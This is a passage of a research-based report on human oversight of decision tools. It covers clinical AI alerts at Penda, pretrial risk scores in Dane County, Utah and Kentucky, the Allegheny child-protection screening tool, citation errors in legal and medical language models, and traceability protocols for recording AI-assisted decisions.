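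How often a tool can interrupt depends mainly on the share of its alerts that are worth reading. Early versions of AI Consult raised red alerts for so many missing details of a patient's history that Penda relaxed the rule, keeping red alerts for missing vital signs, without which a diagnosis is unsafe. In testing, acknowledging one red alert could also trigger another, until engineers fixed the fault. Even with the finished tool, 45% of visits at the start of the study had a red alert on the first check of at least one part of the visit. Sepsis software that interrupted so often would be unusable. AI Consult could interrupt this often because errors are common in these clinics. The panel found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool, and, as the arithmetic in the sepsis example shows, a much larger share of alerts can be right when errors are this common.

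Requiring a response helps only if the response takes some thought. At Penda, clinicians could acknowledge a red window with a click and carry on, and many seem to have done so in the first month. The share of visits in which at least one final check was still red began at 35% to 40% both in the group that could see the alerts and in the group that could not. Some alerts went unheeded because the windows had not appeared properly. TREWS required a judgement about the patient instead of a click, and clinicians gave one for 89% of alerts. This is only moderate support for requiring a judgement, because the two systems differ in many other ways.

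Penda then began giving clinicians feedback. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others, managers discussed real cases in which a red alert had improved care, and each clinician received their own rate of unresolved red alerts and their rank among peers. The share of visits left red fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other group. The reduction in errors was also larger after the first month, but the software became faster and the model's instructions improved during the same period, so the larger reduction can't be attributed to the coaching alone. The clinicians who ignored the most alerts improved at first and then slipped back.

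Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer red alerts. The share of their visits with a red first check fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the silent group. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning, but clinicians could also have learned to write notes that the model accepts. Only tests of their unaided decisions could distinguish the two explanations.

Ranking clinicians by unresolved alerts has a similar problem, because it rewards them for clearing an alert even when the AI is wrong. The AI was wrong in about 1 in 24 of the red alerts that the Kenyan physicians reviewed. A clinic can reduce this risk by having a senior clinician review a sample of alerts and coaching people only on those where the advice was right. It should also keep some clinicians or some days on silent alerts. In the first month, acknowledgement counts alone would have made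 Penda's alerts look effective, and only the comparison with the silent group showed that they were changing very little.

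## Risk scores in courts and child protection

Pretrial risk scores estimate how likely an arrested person is to miss a court date or commit a new offence if released before trial. The judge can release the person on a promise to return or require cash bail, a deposit the person must pay to get out. The scores are meant to reduce two mistakes: jailing someone who would have stayed out of trouble and releasing someone who then commits a crime. A judge has no way of finding out about the first mistake, whereas a doctor who ignores a correct alert may learn of the error when the patient gets worse.

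### How a pretrial score reaches a judge

The score that researchers have studied most closely is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), whose development the philanthropic foundation Arnold Ventures funded. Dane County, Wisconsin, tested it in a randomised trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe the protocol:

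1. Court staff calculate the PSA from the person's age, charge and criminal record. It rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new offence from 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of violence. It does not use race or gender.
2. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation of cash bail or a "signature bond", which requires only a signed promise to return.
3. If the case number ends in an even digit, the judicial officer, called a commissioner, receives a printout of the scores and the recommendation. If it ends in an odd digit, nobody at the hearing sees them.
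4. The commissioner reads a police statement, hears both lawyers and decides. The commissioner may accept, change or ignore the recommendation, and Imai and colleagues mention no duty to explain a departure.
5. The researchers record the scores, the decision, and any missed court dates or new offences over the next two years.

This is an AI-first protocol because the commissioner has the recommendation before deciding and never records an unaided judgement. The Associated Press (2019) reported a hearing where the commissioner called the case "a close call" and followed the score, releasing a man with three pending cases. If commissioners use the score mainly to settle close calls, it will change few decisions.

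### Different people get bail, but outcomes stay the same

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the decisions in the trial's first 1,891 cases. The table shows how often commissioners required cash bail.

| Recommendation | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% of 344 cases | 52% of 335 cases |
| Signature bond | 15% of 599 cases | 11% of 613 cases |
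| All cases | 25% of 943 cases | 26% of 948 cases |

Seeing the score moved commissioners' decisions towards its recommendation, though they still departed from it in 24% of cases, compared with 30% when they could not see it. The changes went in both directions and cancelled out, so the total does not show the score's effect.

The full trial confirmed that the score changed some decisions. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that among people rated 5 out of 6 for risk of a new offence, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner saw the score and 58% when the commissioner did not. The score had no detectable effect on new offences, which followed in 28% of cases with it and 27% without it. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

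Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call their best guesses. One is that the PSA predicts poorly in Dane County, since people with high scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low scores. This evidence is weaker than it looks because it covers only people who spent at least one day out of jail before their case ended. If commissioners kept the riskiest high scorers in jail, those who got out would have been less likely to miss court than high scorers in general.

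The other explanation is that bail rarely changes what people do. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave under a lighter condition but not under a stricter one. If the score changed the decision in 13% of all cases, as it did among people rated 5, and those cases were typical, the outcome would change in about 0.7% of all cases (0.13 × 0.05). Even a very accurate score could do little good when the decision it informs has so little effect. Before buying a score, a court should find out whether that decision affects the outcome.

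This trial may have mismeasured the score's effect because the same commissioners worked both with and without it. Medical trials that randomise examinations rather than doctors have the same weakness. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulated judges and the Dane County data to examine how judges' biases can distort the measured effect. Imai and colleagues tested for carry-over between cases and found none, but Wang and Baiocchi point out that they acknowledged their test might have been too weak to detect it.

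### Utah judges and the limits of a risk score

A trial in four Utah counties had a different starting point, because judges there were much harsher than the PSA. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analyse 9,855 cases in which a judge worked from files alone:

1. The judge opened the case online and read the charges and a short sworn police statement. No lawyer or defendant spoke.
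2. In a random half of cases, the file also contained the PSA and its recommendation.
3. The judge chose release, cash bail or continued detention, and the system recorded the choice.

The PSA recommended release in about two-thirds of cases. Judges who could see it released 24% of all defendants, compared with 18% for judges who could not. Those who could see it followed only about 28% of its recommendations to release.

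Whether the extra releases were an improvement depends on how bad one thinks unnecessary bail is. In the Utah analysis, the more harm Imai and colleagues assigned to cash bail, the more often decisions made with the PSA rated better than unaided ones. When they assigned little harm to it, the judges' harsher unaided decisions could rate better, or the comparison could be inconclusive. A court has to decide how bad it considers unnecessary bail before it can say whether a score works.

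Imai and colleagues also point to a flaw in risk scores. A risk score predicts what will happen if the judge releases someone, but the judge needs to know what difference bail would make. Two defendants who each have a 30% chance of committing an offence if released without bail get the same score, even if bail would cut the risk to 10% for one and leave it unchanged for the other. Bail may even raise the risk for some people, for instance if paying it leaves them short of money. Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores" that take into account the outcomes with and without bail, but they have not built one for any court.

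### Mistakes that nobody can see

To judge whether the PSA improved decisions, a researcher has to count two kinds of mistake. A release error is giving a signature bond to someone who then commits an offence. A bail error is requiring cash bail from someone who would not have committed an offence on a signature bond. Release errors can be counted from the records, but bail errors cannot, because nobody knows what the person would have done on a signature bond. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

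Comparing the offences of people whom strict and lenient judges released does not solve it, because a strict judge releases safer people. Randomising the score does solve part of it. Let S be the share of people who would commit no offence if they received a signature bond. Some of them receive one and the rest are bail errors, so

bail errors = S − P(signature bond and no offence).

Random assignment makes S the same, apart from chance, in the cases with and without the score. It therefore cancels when one group is subtracted from the other:

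change in bail errors = P(signature bond and no offence, without score) − P(signature bond and no offence, with score).

Both terms on the right are observable. The preliminary Dane County data give:

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new offence | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new offence | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

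Release errors fell by 1.1 percentage points and bail errors by 0.7, but both drops are small enough that they could be due to chance. The change in bail errors is known even though the total in each group is not. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who developed this method and applied it to slightly updated data, also found no significant improvement. They found no evidence that seeing the score made commissioners more accurate when they overrode the recommendation.

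No defendant in the trial had a decision made by the PSA alone, so the method can estimate only a range for how it would have performed. That range still shows that following every PSA recommendation would have produced substantially more bail errors than the commissioners made. A large language model also did worse than the commissioners, but that test dates from 2024 and is weak evidence about current models. Keeping a person in charge was therefore justified in Dane County, but giving that person the score had no measurable benefit.

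### A default that wore off in Kentucky

Kentucky went further than Dane County by making release the default for most defendants. The state has scored defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed, but until 2011 judges could disregard the scores. A new law then required judges to consider them and set this protocol:

1. A pretrial officer scores the defendant as low, moderate or high risk.
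2. The officer gives the judge the score and details of the case, usually by telephone soon after the arrest.
3. For low and moderate risk, the default is release without money bail.
4. The judge may depart from the default but has to give a reason. A few words are enough.
5. The pretrial agency records the score and the bail decision.

Stevenson observed in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* that supporters and critics of risk scores were then arguing with virtually no evidence about the scores' effects in use. Her study of Kentucky provided some. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared.

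The law had a smaller effect on how many defendants got out of jail. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the release rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67%. If judges had released everyone to whom the default applied, the rate would have risen by 37 points, about nine times as much. The 13-point figure is larger partly because many people who would previously have paid bail now got out without paying. The median judge overruled the default about two-thirds of the time.

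This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in Kentucky's courts could have contributed to the rise or the fall. A court still has good reason to track its override rate for several years, because the effect faded and a six-month evaluation would have reported a success.

The economist Alex Albright separated the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the score. Judges already had scores before June 2011. From then on, they also received a recommendation of no money bail, but only for defendants who scored below a cut-off. Albright compared how decisions changed on either side of the cut-off and found that the recommendation alone increased the use of lenient bail by 50%.

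Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a mistake. If a released defendant commits a serious crime, only a judge who followed the recommendation can cite it in their defence. This fits the fact that a mistaken release can make the news, while a mistaken decision to set bail is invisible. It also means that a court can change judges' decisions without giving them any new information. Whether that is useful or dangerous depends on how good the recommendation is.

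Following a recommendation may not always protect a judge. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), which examines how concerns about legitimacy affect judges' use of scores, argues that a score that misrepresents risk can damage the standing of the official who uses it. A few such cases might be enough to make judges return to their old habits, though nobody has shown that this happened in Kentucky.

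### Harsher departures for Black defendants

Albright found that Kentucky judges overrode the lenient default recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. Axios reported a similar pattern in a Harvard experiment, where participants who saw a risk score were more likely to lower their own estimate for white defendants and raise it for Black defendants.

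A small difference in how often judges override recommendations can create a racial gap that the recommendations didn't have. Suppose the default is lenient bail for 70% of both Black and white defendants, and judges override it for half of those Black defendants and 40% of those white defendants. Then 35% of all Black defendants and 42% of all white defendants get lenient bail through the default. These rates are invented, but they show why a court can't establish that its decisions are fair by testing only the score.

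Cases with the same score can still differ. A judge may know details of the charge that the score omits, and these could vary on average between the groups. Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024), in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, found that judges who departed from recommendations often did so because they gave more weight than the score did to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge. If police arrest Black people more readily, a judge who counts past arrests heavily will treat them more harshly without considering race directly. The gap is real in either case, but the remedy depends on its cause.

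Anwar and colleagues also found that a defendant's outcome depended heavily on the judge. 15% of judges followed the score's release recommendations less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. The researchers could not explain half of this variation by anything they could observe about the judges. Judges who often followed the recommendations released more than three times as many people as those who seldom did, with no difference in recidivism rates. Racial gaps in detention were smaller among judges who followed the recommendations more often.

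The recidivism figures cover everyone whose case went to a judge, including people the judge detained, which avoids the main problem of selective labels. They support releasing more people only if the two groups of judges had similar defendants. If they did, the result agrees with the Dane County estimate that stricter conditions prevent few offences.

### Seeing the score first or predicting first

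None of these courts asked judges to record a decision before seeing the score. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton tested whether that would matter in a 2021 experiment, *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis via Crowdsourcing Studies*, with lay people recruited online:

1. Each participant read short profiles of real offenders and predicted whether each would be rearrested.
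2. In the AI-first order, the risk score appeared with the profile.
3. In the human-first order, the participant made a prediction, then saw the score and could revise.
4. The participant's last answer stood, and the researchers recorded the predictions and the time taken.

Participants who saw the score from the start ended up with much the same predictions as those who made a prediction before seeing it, so they did not anchor on the score. The veterinary radiologists, by contrast, responded more strongly to the AI's flags when they saw them from the start.

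The experiment is weak evidence about judges. Participants spent less than 10 seconds on most cases, and they often predicted a rearrest while putting its probability well below 50%. A judge is unlikely to use the same threshold, and judges also weigh matters other than the risk of rearrest. The score was also one of the two least accurate systems in *Beyond AI advice*. Still, the result suggests that asking judges for a first judgement would not change their final one much. The reason to ask would be to record, for the first time, which decisions the score had changed.

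### A hotline in Allegheny County

Child protection agencies face a similar choice at an earlier stage. When someone reports that a child may be in danger, the agency has to decide whether to investigate the family. Since August 2016, workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have made this decision with the Allegheny Family Screening Tool:

1. Someone calls the county's hotline, and a worker called a call screener takes down the allegation and looks up the family in the county's records.
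2. The tool uses those records to calculate a score from 1 to 20. It estimates the risk that the county will remove the child from home within two years. The score does not take account of what the caller said.
3. The screener considers the score along with the allegation and recommends whether to investigate.
4. If the score is above a set threshold, investigation is the default, which the county calls a "mandatory screen-in". Only a supervisor can approve a departure.
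5. The county's system records the score and the decision.

The protocol is AI-first, but overriding a high score requires two people. In Kentucky, a judge could override the default alone by giving a brief reason. Overriding the Kentucky default makes the decision harsher, whereas overriding a mandatory screen-in spares the family an investigation.

Like a pretrial score, the tool has the weakness that it predicts an event, not whether intervening would help. The event it predicts, a child's removal from home, is also a decision by the county and its courts. If officials have been too quick to remove children from poor families, a tool that predicts removals accurately will rate poor families as high risk even when the children are safe.

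### Workers who noticed wrong scores

A fault in the Allegheny software allowed an unusual test of whether screeners relied too much on its risk scores. For a time after the launch, the system miscalculated some of the tool's inputs, so screeners unknowingly saw wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores screeners had seen and the decisions they had made.

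Workers had changed their decisions after the tool was introduced, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow the displayed score when it was wrong than when it was right, even for mandatory screen-ins, which they could override only with a supervisor's approval.

The test avoids the problem of hidden outcomes. De-Arteaga and colleagues could identify a wrong score by recalculating it, so they did not need to know what would have happened to a child whose family the county left alone. The test is good evidence that experienced workers can catch errors in a live system without being warned.

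The case does not show that workers would catch every kind of error. The fault affected inputs that they could check against the family's records, and they also knew what the caller had alleged. If the model gave too much weight to, say, a parent's use of public services, the score would be consistent with the records and nothing would look wrong. The case supports giving the person who can override a score access to the data behind it and to relevant facts that it leaves out. The support is moderate because this was one fault in one county and the wrong scores were not assigned at random.

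### Racial gaps with and without the workers

The same workers also reduced a racial disparity. For *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues analysed four years of Allegheny decisions and interviewed screeners. If the county had followed the tool alone, the share of reports investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children, compared with 9 points when workers made the decisions. Workers said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for what they took to be the tool's limitations.

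County officials objected that the comparison was hypothetical, since the tool never decided alone. This is a fair defence of the county, but in making it the officials conceded the main point, that the system's fairness depended on the people overriding the tool. The comparison also does not show whether the workers' decisions were better. A smaller gap could mean that they spared Black families needless investigations or that they missed some children in danger. Cheng and colleagues found less clear results for accuracy than for disparity, partly because the county learns much less about children whose families it does not investigate.

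### A randomised trial with hospital records

Grimon and Mills dealt with that problem by measuring harm in a way that did not depend on the agency's decision. In *Better Together?* (2025), they report a field experiment in a US county where teams of workers decide which reports to investigate:

1. The agency received a report, and a team met to discuss it.
2. For a random selection of reports, the team also saw an algorithm's risk score.
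3. The team decided whether to investigate, and no score forced its decision.
4. The researchers recorded the decisions and linked the children to hospital records.

Hospitals treat injured children whether or not anyone investigated their families, so the researchers could observe hospital visits for child injuries in both groups. Giving teams the score reduced these visits by roughly 30% and narrowed racial disparities in the agency's contact with families. Serious injuries are rare, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

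The teams did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score let them spend more of the discussion on the new allegation, which the algorithm could not assess. If so, the score helped by summarising a long record. Their study is the best evidence that a risk score can improve decisions in either field, though it comes from a single county. It supports giving a score to a team that has further information and letting the team decide.

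The Dane County and child protection trials both randomised whether decision-makers saw a score and left them free to ignore it, but only the child protection trial found better outcomes. An investigation can lead to help for a family or to a child's removal from danger, so choosing better which families to investigate can plausibly prevent injuries. Cash bail, by contrast, seems to change few people's behaviour.

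### When overrides help and when they harm

A general rule for or against overriding risk scores would be a mistake, because the effects of overrides vary by setting. In Kentucky and in the findings of Anwar and colleagues, overrides were associated with more detention and wider racial gaps, which supports having judges follow the scores more closely in those settings. In Allegheny, overrides caught wrong scores and narrowed a racial gap, which supports protecting workers' discretion there. The general case for relying on human oversight is weak, but these cases give some idea of when an override is likely to be worthwhile.

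The information people can add to the score probably matters most. The Allegheny screeners had both the caller's allegation and the family's records, while the tool used only the records. A Utah judge had a paragraph or two from the police and no hearing, and so had much less to add. A judge who overrides the score because of the defendant's record may be counting that record twice, since the score already includes it.

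A judge can expect criticism for releasing someone who commits a crime but hardly any for setting bail needlessly, so overrides will tend to be harsh. Screeners face a similar pressure, because their agency will be blamed if it fails to investigate a child who later dies. Yet in Allegheny, screeners who overrode high scores chose not to investigate. Requiring a supervisor's agreement may have helped by sharing the responsibility, but the available studies cannot separate its effect from that of better information.

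Requiring judges to give a reason is not enough. The Kentucky judges had to give one, and the median judge still overruled the default in about two-thirds of cases. A phrase such as "flight risk" explains nothing if it would fit any defendant. A more useful rule would require the judge to name a fact the score leaves out, or to say why a fact it includes deserves more weight. The court could then review the reasons and outcomes together and check whether judges accept the same reason equally often for Black and white defendants.

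The evidence moderately supports recording every override and comparing override rates by race and by decision-maker, because the rates in these studies differed enough on both to matter. It only weakly supports requiring a second person's approval. None of these studies randomly assigned cases to an approval rule, so a county that introduces one should first apply it to a random half of its cases.

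An agency also has to decide how to learn whether overrides were right. Counting new arrests among people whom judges released against the recommendation will reveal mistaken releases, but not mistaken detentions ordered against it. Tracking only the families a hotline screens out has the same limit. A court can compare similar cases assigned by chance to judges who override more or less often, and an agency can use hospital records, as Grimon and Mills did. Without such a check, any system will gradually move towards more detention or more investigations, because only its lenient mistakes are visible.

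### Where the tools stand in 2026

As of June 2026, dozens of US jurisdictions give judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), nearly always as advice, according to the Utah analysis by Imai and colleagues. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that Dane County would provide the score for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. The summary of the final results from the county's own trial, which showed no benefit and no harm, came four years later.

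Child protection tools have been more contested. In 2022 Oregon stopped using a tool modelled partly on Allegheny County's, after the Associated Press reported on racial disparities in Allegheny. In 2023 it reported that the US Justice Department was examining whether the Allegheny tool discriminated against families with disabilities. Neither event establishes whether such tools protect children, but the trial by Grimon and Mills suggests that at least one did. A county that already uses a score could repeat that trial cheaply by hiding the score in a random half of reports and tracking the children through hospital records.

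## Traceability: linking an AI output to its sources and to the decision

Researchers could test the Allegheny screeners only because the county's records let them work out afterwards what each score should have been. Traceability is the ability to follow an AI output back to its sources, inputs and model version, and forward to the decision it influenced. It takes four links. Suppose an accountant has to decide whether a client company can survive another year, and an AI system advises her. Someone reviewing her decision later would need to follow:

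- each claim to its source, such as the page of the lender's letter behind the claim that the company has defaulted on a loan;
- the AI output to its inputs and model version;
- the AI output to the judgement she made before she saw it;
- her final decision to her reasons.

An organisation can have some of these links without the others. For example, an AI answer may have perfect references even though no one recorded what the accountant thought before she read it.

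### Real citations that do not support the claim

Language models sometimes produce false statements, including references to works that do not exist. These errors are known as hallucinations. Suppliers of legal research software have tried to prevent them with retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a database, adds the documents it finds to the model's input, and has the model write an answer from them. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested such claims between March and May 2024:

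1. The researchers registered 202 legal questions before the test. Most concerned general law, differences between courts or recent changes in the law. Others contained a false premise or asked for a simple fact.
2. They put each question to three commercial tools and to GPT-4, which had no database to search.
3. Legal experts read the answers and the sources cited. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source for something the source does not support. They counted it as incomplete if the tool gave no real answer or no source for its key claims.

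| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4. Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI only because it rarely gave a complete answer. Among complete answers, the hallucination rate is 46% for Ask Practical Law AI, 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI.

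Magesh and colleagues call a citation "misgrounded" if it points to a source that does not support the claim. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court case on fraudulent loans as support for the opposite of what the court decided. Lexis+ AI presented a Missouri ban on sleeping on state land as current law, and linked to the state supreme court decision that struck it down. A lawyer can quickly find out that a case is invented by searching for it, but she has to read a real case to discover that the citation to it is misgrounded.

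Long answers make this harder. If each claim has a probability s of being sound, and errors are independent, the probability that an answer with n claims is entirely sound is sⁿ. At 95% per claim, an answer with four claims is entirely sound 81% of the time, and one with 12 claims 54% of the time. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which probably explains part of the gap between the two tools.

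These rates are for products from early 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the researchers tested it. The rates should not be applied to current tools, but a citation can still be real without supporting the claim it is attached to.

### Medical answers, statement by statement

Medical answers have the same weakness. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, built an automated test called SourceCheckup:

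1. GPT-4 wrote 1,200 questions from pages of the Mayo Clinic, the clinical reference UpToDate and a Reddit forum where people put questions to doctors.
2. Five systems answered the questions and listed their sources. One was GPT-4 with web search. The others were GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Mistral Medium and Gemini Pro, all without search.
3. GPT-4 split each answer into single statements and compared every statement with every source listed.

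Without web search, only 40% to 70% of the web addresses worked. Most of the rest probably never existed, because an internet archive held copies of at most 6.5% of the missing pages the researchers looked up for each model. With web search, invented addresses were no longer a problem, but about 30% of statements still had no support in any listed source, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement. Across the five systems, about 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported by their listed sources.

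An unsupported statement may still be true, so these are not rates of bad medical advice. The test was lenient in that any source in the list could support any statement. GPT-4 also marked the answers, including its own. On 284 pairs of statements and sources, it agreed with the majority of three doctors 88% of the time, more often than the doctors agreed with one another on average. The journal version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), adds that independent assessments by doctors support the results.

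Newer models still make mistakes with references. Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* that earlier models often invented or misattributed references when asked about orthopaedic guidelines. *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination* tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on questions from a specialist training examination. In one of the GPT-5 conditions, the researchers could fully verify about 62% of citations to journal articles and 36% of citations to books. The tests differ too much to show how fast models are improving, but a user would still need to check GPT-5's references.

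A citation can also be real and support the claim, yet still be the wrong basis for a decision. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. A trial in adults may fully support a statement about a dose and still be a poor guide to treating a child. Software can easily check whether a source exists, and it can help check whether the source supports the claim. In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, software checks each claim in an answer separately and traces it back to a source. The doctor usually needs to judge whether the source suits the patient.

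### The right number in the wrong table

Automatic checks can fail even on plain figures. Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, took 18 figures from three banks' annual reports and tested whether a search could find each one's source page among 1,406 pages. An ordinary text search ranked the right page first for 13 figures and in the top three for all 18. Keeping only pages that contained the number, the year and the unit did not improve either result.

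In one of the five misses, the search was for the £36 million that Barclays had set aside against its lowest-risk group of UK mortgages. The top result also had £36 million for the same year and type of mortgage, but that was the total of a different table, and the lowest-risk group accounted for only £7 million of it. A link to that page would look convincing, so for figures in tables Huang and colleagues want the record to give the document version, page, table, row, column, period and unit.

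Human checking did not give a clear answer either. One person confirmed all 18 figures. Two others, who reported accounting experience, later compared each figure with its source, and 16 of their 36 responses noted at least one discrepancy or doubt. Nobody has settled who was right, so these responses do not give an error rate, but they suggest that "a person checked the source" is weaker assurance than it sounds.

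### Invented cases in court filings

The most public failures have been in court. In 2023 a New York lawyer faced sanctions for a brief that cited cases invented by ChatGPT. Magesh and colleagues report that many similar incidents followed, and that by May 2024 more than 25 US federal judges had ordered lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI. They also mention a 2024 report that even a specialised legal tool, Lexis+ AI, had cited cases dated 2025.

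The known incidents are a poor measure of how often lawyers file bad citations, because they include only those that somebody caught, and an invented case is the easiest kind to catch. The opposing lawyer also has a strong reason to look up every case. A medical note or an audit file rarely has such a hostile reader, so an invented reference could survive there for years.

Requiring lawyers to disclose AI use warns the judge to be careful but does not link any claim to a source. Requiring them to attach the passage they rely on from each case would help more, because an invented case has no such passage, and it would be much easier to spot a real case that does not support the claim.

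### Whether anyone opens the source

A link protects the user only if someone follows it. Magesh and colleagues and Wu and colleagues tested the answers, not what readers did with them, so their results cannot show how often users open the sources. *When fluency outpaces provenance* gives good reasons, though no measurements, to expect that many do not. Users may lack the time, database access, language skills or knowledge to check, and checking becomes an extra task after they already have a convenient answer.

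Checking a few sources at random gives little protection against bad citations. If one of eight citations is bad, a reader who opens two has a 25% chance of finding it. It is more useful to open the sources for the claims that would change the decision. A list of links may do harm if people are reassured by it but never open the links, much as explanations made wrong advice more persuasive in some of the experiments with doctors.

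The tests strongly support checking that a source backs the claim, not merely that it exists, before anyone relies on the claim for an important decision. Software can log each time a user opens a source, so an organisation can measure how often this happens. If users hardly ever open the sources, the organisation should treat the answers as unsourced.

### Why running the model again is not enough

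A court can recalculate a simple risk score years later from the same inputs because the score is a fixed formula, but it may not be able to reproduce a language model's output. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* notes that the same prompt may produce different outputs, that models change quickly, and that commercial web interfaces hide some of the instructions and settings.

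The record has to contain the output word for word, the full input (including any standing instructions and the documents the software retrieved), the model version, the settings and the time. Without the input, nobody can tell whether a wrong answer came from the model or from a missing document. A hospital that discovers a fault in one release also needs the recorded version to find the patients it affected.

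Users cannot always find out exactly which version of a model they used. Huang and colleagues used an OpenAI model to help prepare their paper but report that they could give only its display name, because no public identifier for the exact model was available. A buyer who needs traceability should ask for a contract that fixes the model version and requires notice of changes.

### A protocol for accounting judgements

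Huang and colleagues also propose a protocol that covers all four links, for judgements such as whether a company can stay in business. It is human-first and has four stages:

1. The accountant records a conclusion, the main evidence for it and her confidence from 0 to 100. The AI panel stays hidden until she has done so.
2. The panel shows the AI's conclusion, its reason for each claim and the place in the evidence file that supports it. It also lists missing information, unresolved assumptions and facts that would change the advice. It should not present a percentage as reliable unless someone has tested how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy.
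3. The accountant rates her agreement with the advice from 1 to 7. She writes down what evidence either side missed and where her reasoning differs. In some versions she can then challenge the model and read its reply.
4. She decides, gives her reasons and signs. The record keeps her first judgement, the AI output, her answers from the third stage and the final conclusion.

Before signing, the accountant has to deal with any claim that she or the software has marked as disputed or unsupported. She can resolve the problem, accept the claim and say why, or withhold a decision. The last option is valuable because people are more likely to invent a conclusion when a form requires one.

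Software can enforce the order of events with a few rules. The accountant must first record a judgement with a valid confidence value. The AI output may appear only after that, and it must match the stored version. The answers about the advice must follow the output and may not be blank. A challenge to the model needs a reply before the accountant can finish, and nothing may follow the final decision.

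Huang and colleagues tested these rules on 26 invented sequences of events, 21 of them faulty, and the software gave the intended verdict on all 26. A separate program that checks the contents of the finished record gave the right verdict on 33 invented records, 31 of them faulty. Neither program is enough by itself, because the one that checks the order of events does not verify that a first conclusion exists, and the one that checks the contents does not verify the order.

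The researchers designed both the rules and the faults, so the perfect scores show only that software can apply the rules. They also built an incorrect record that they expected an extended version of the contents checker to accept. The record's text specified one figure from a table, but its structured fields consistently pointed to another. The program accepted the record because it compares fields and does not interpret the text.

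### What nobody has tested

No accountant has yet used the protocol, so there is no evidence that it improves decisions. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and name several ways the protocol could do harm. Accountants could anchor on a mistaken first judgement or come to answer the questions by rote, and a further exchange with the model could make bad advice more persuasive. The protocol also takes time to follow. It includes a scheme for deciding which tasks an AI may lead, but when two people applied the scheme to 20 invented cases, both reached a clear classification in only 12.

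The experiment they outline could show whether the questions in the third stage help. It could not answer the most important question, whether judging first helps, because every participant would record a first judgement before the researchers assigned them to a group. To test that, the researchers would need another group that sees the AI output from the start.

The medical experiments gave conflicting results on whether judging first helps, so the main reason to keep that step is the record it leaves.

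### Cognitive Core: a ledger of the AI's own steps

Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, starts from the other end and records how the AI reached its answer. His design, Cognitive Core, is for decisions such as insurance appeals and loan changes:

1. The AI works through the case in separate operations of nine kinds, such as retrieving documents, checking rules, challenging a draft decision and reflecting on whether the challenge is sound. Each operation produces output in a fixed format.
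2. An operation called "govern" assigns one of four levels of review. The decision takes effect at once, takes effect with a chance of a later spot check, waits for a person's approval, or goes on hold.
3. For cases that wait, a person sees the AI's work and approves or rejects the decision.
4. A ledger records each operation, the AI's reason for choosing it and any human action.

Here AI triages the cases, and those that wait then get an AI-first review. The reviewer never records an unaided judgement, so the decision can't be linked to an earlier human view.

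| Link | Accounting protocol | Cognitive Core |
|---|---|---|
| Claim to source | Place in the evidence file for each claim | Sources consulted and evidence cited at each step |
| Output to inputs and version | Stored output, with versions of the sources | Ledger of every operation |
| AI output to earlier human judgement | Required before the output appears | None |
| Decision to reasons | The accountant's signed reasons | The AI's written reasons and the reviewer's approval |

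The ledger is designed to reveal tampering. It uses a hash, a short code calculated from a piece of data, which changes if anyone alters the data. The hash of each entry also depends on the entry before it:

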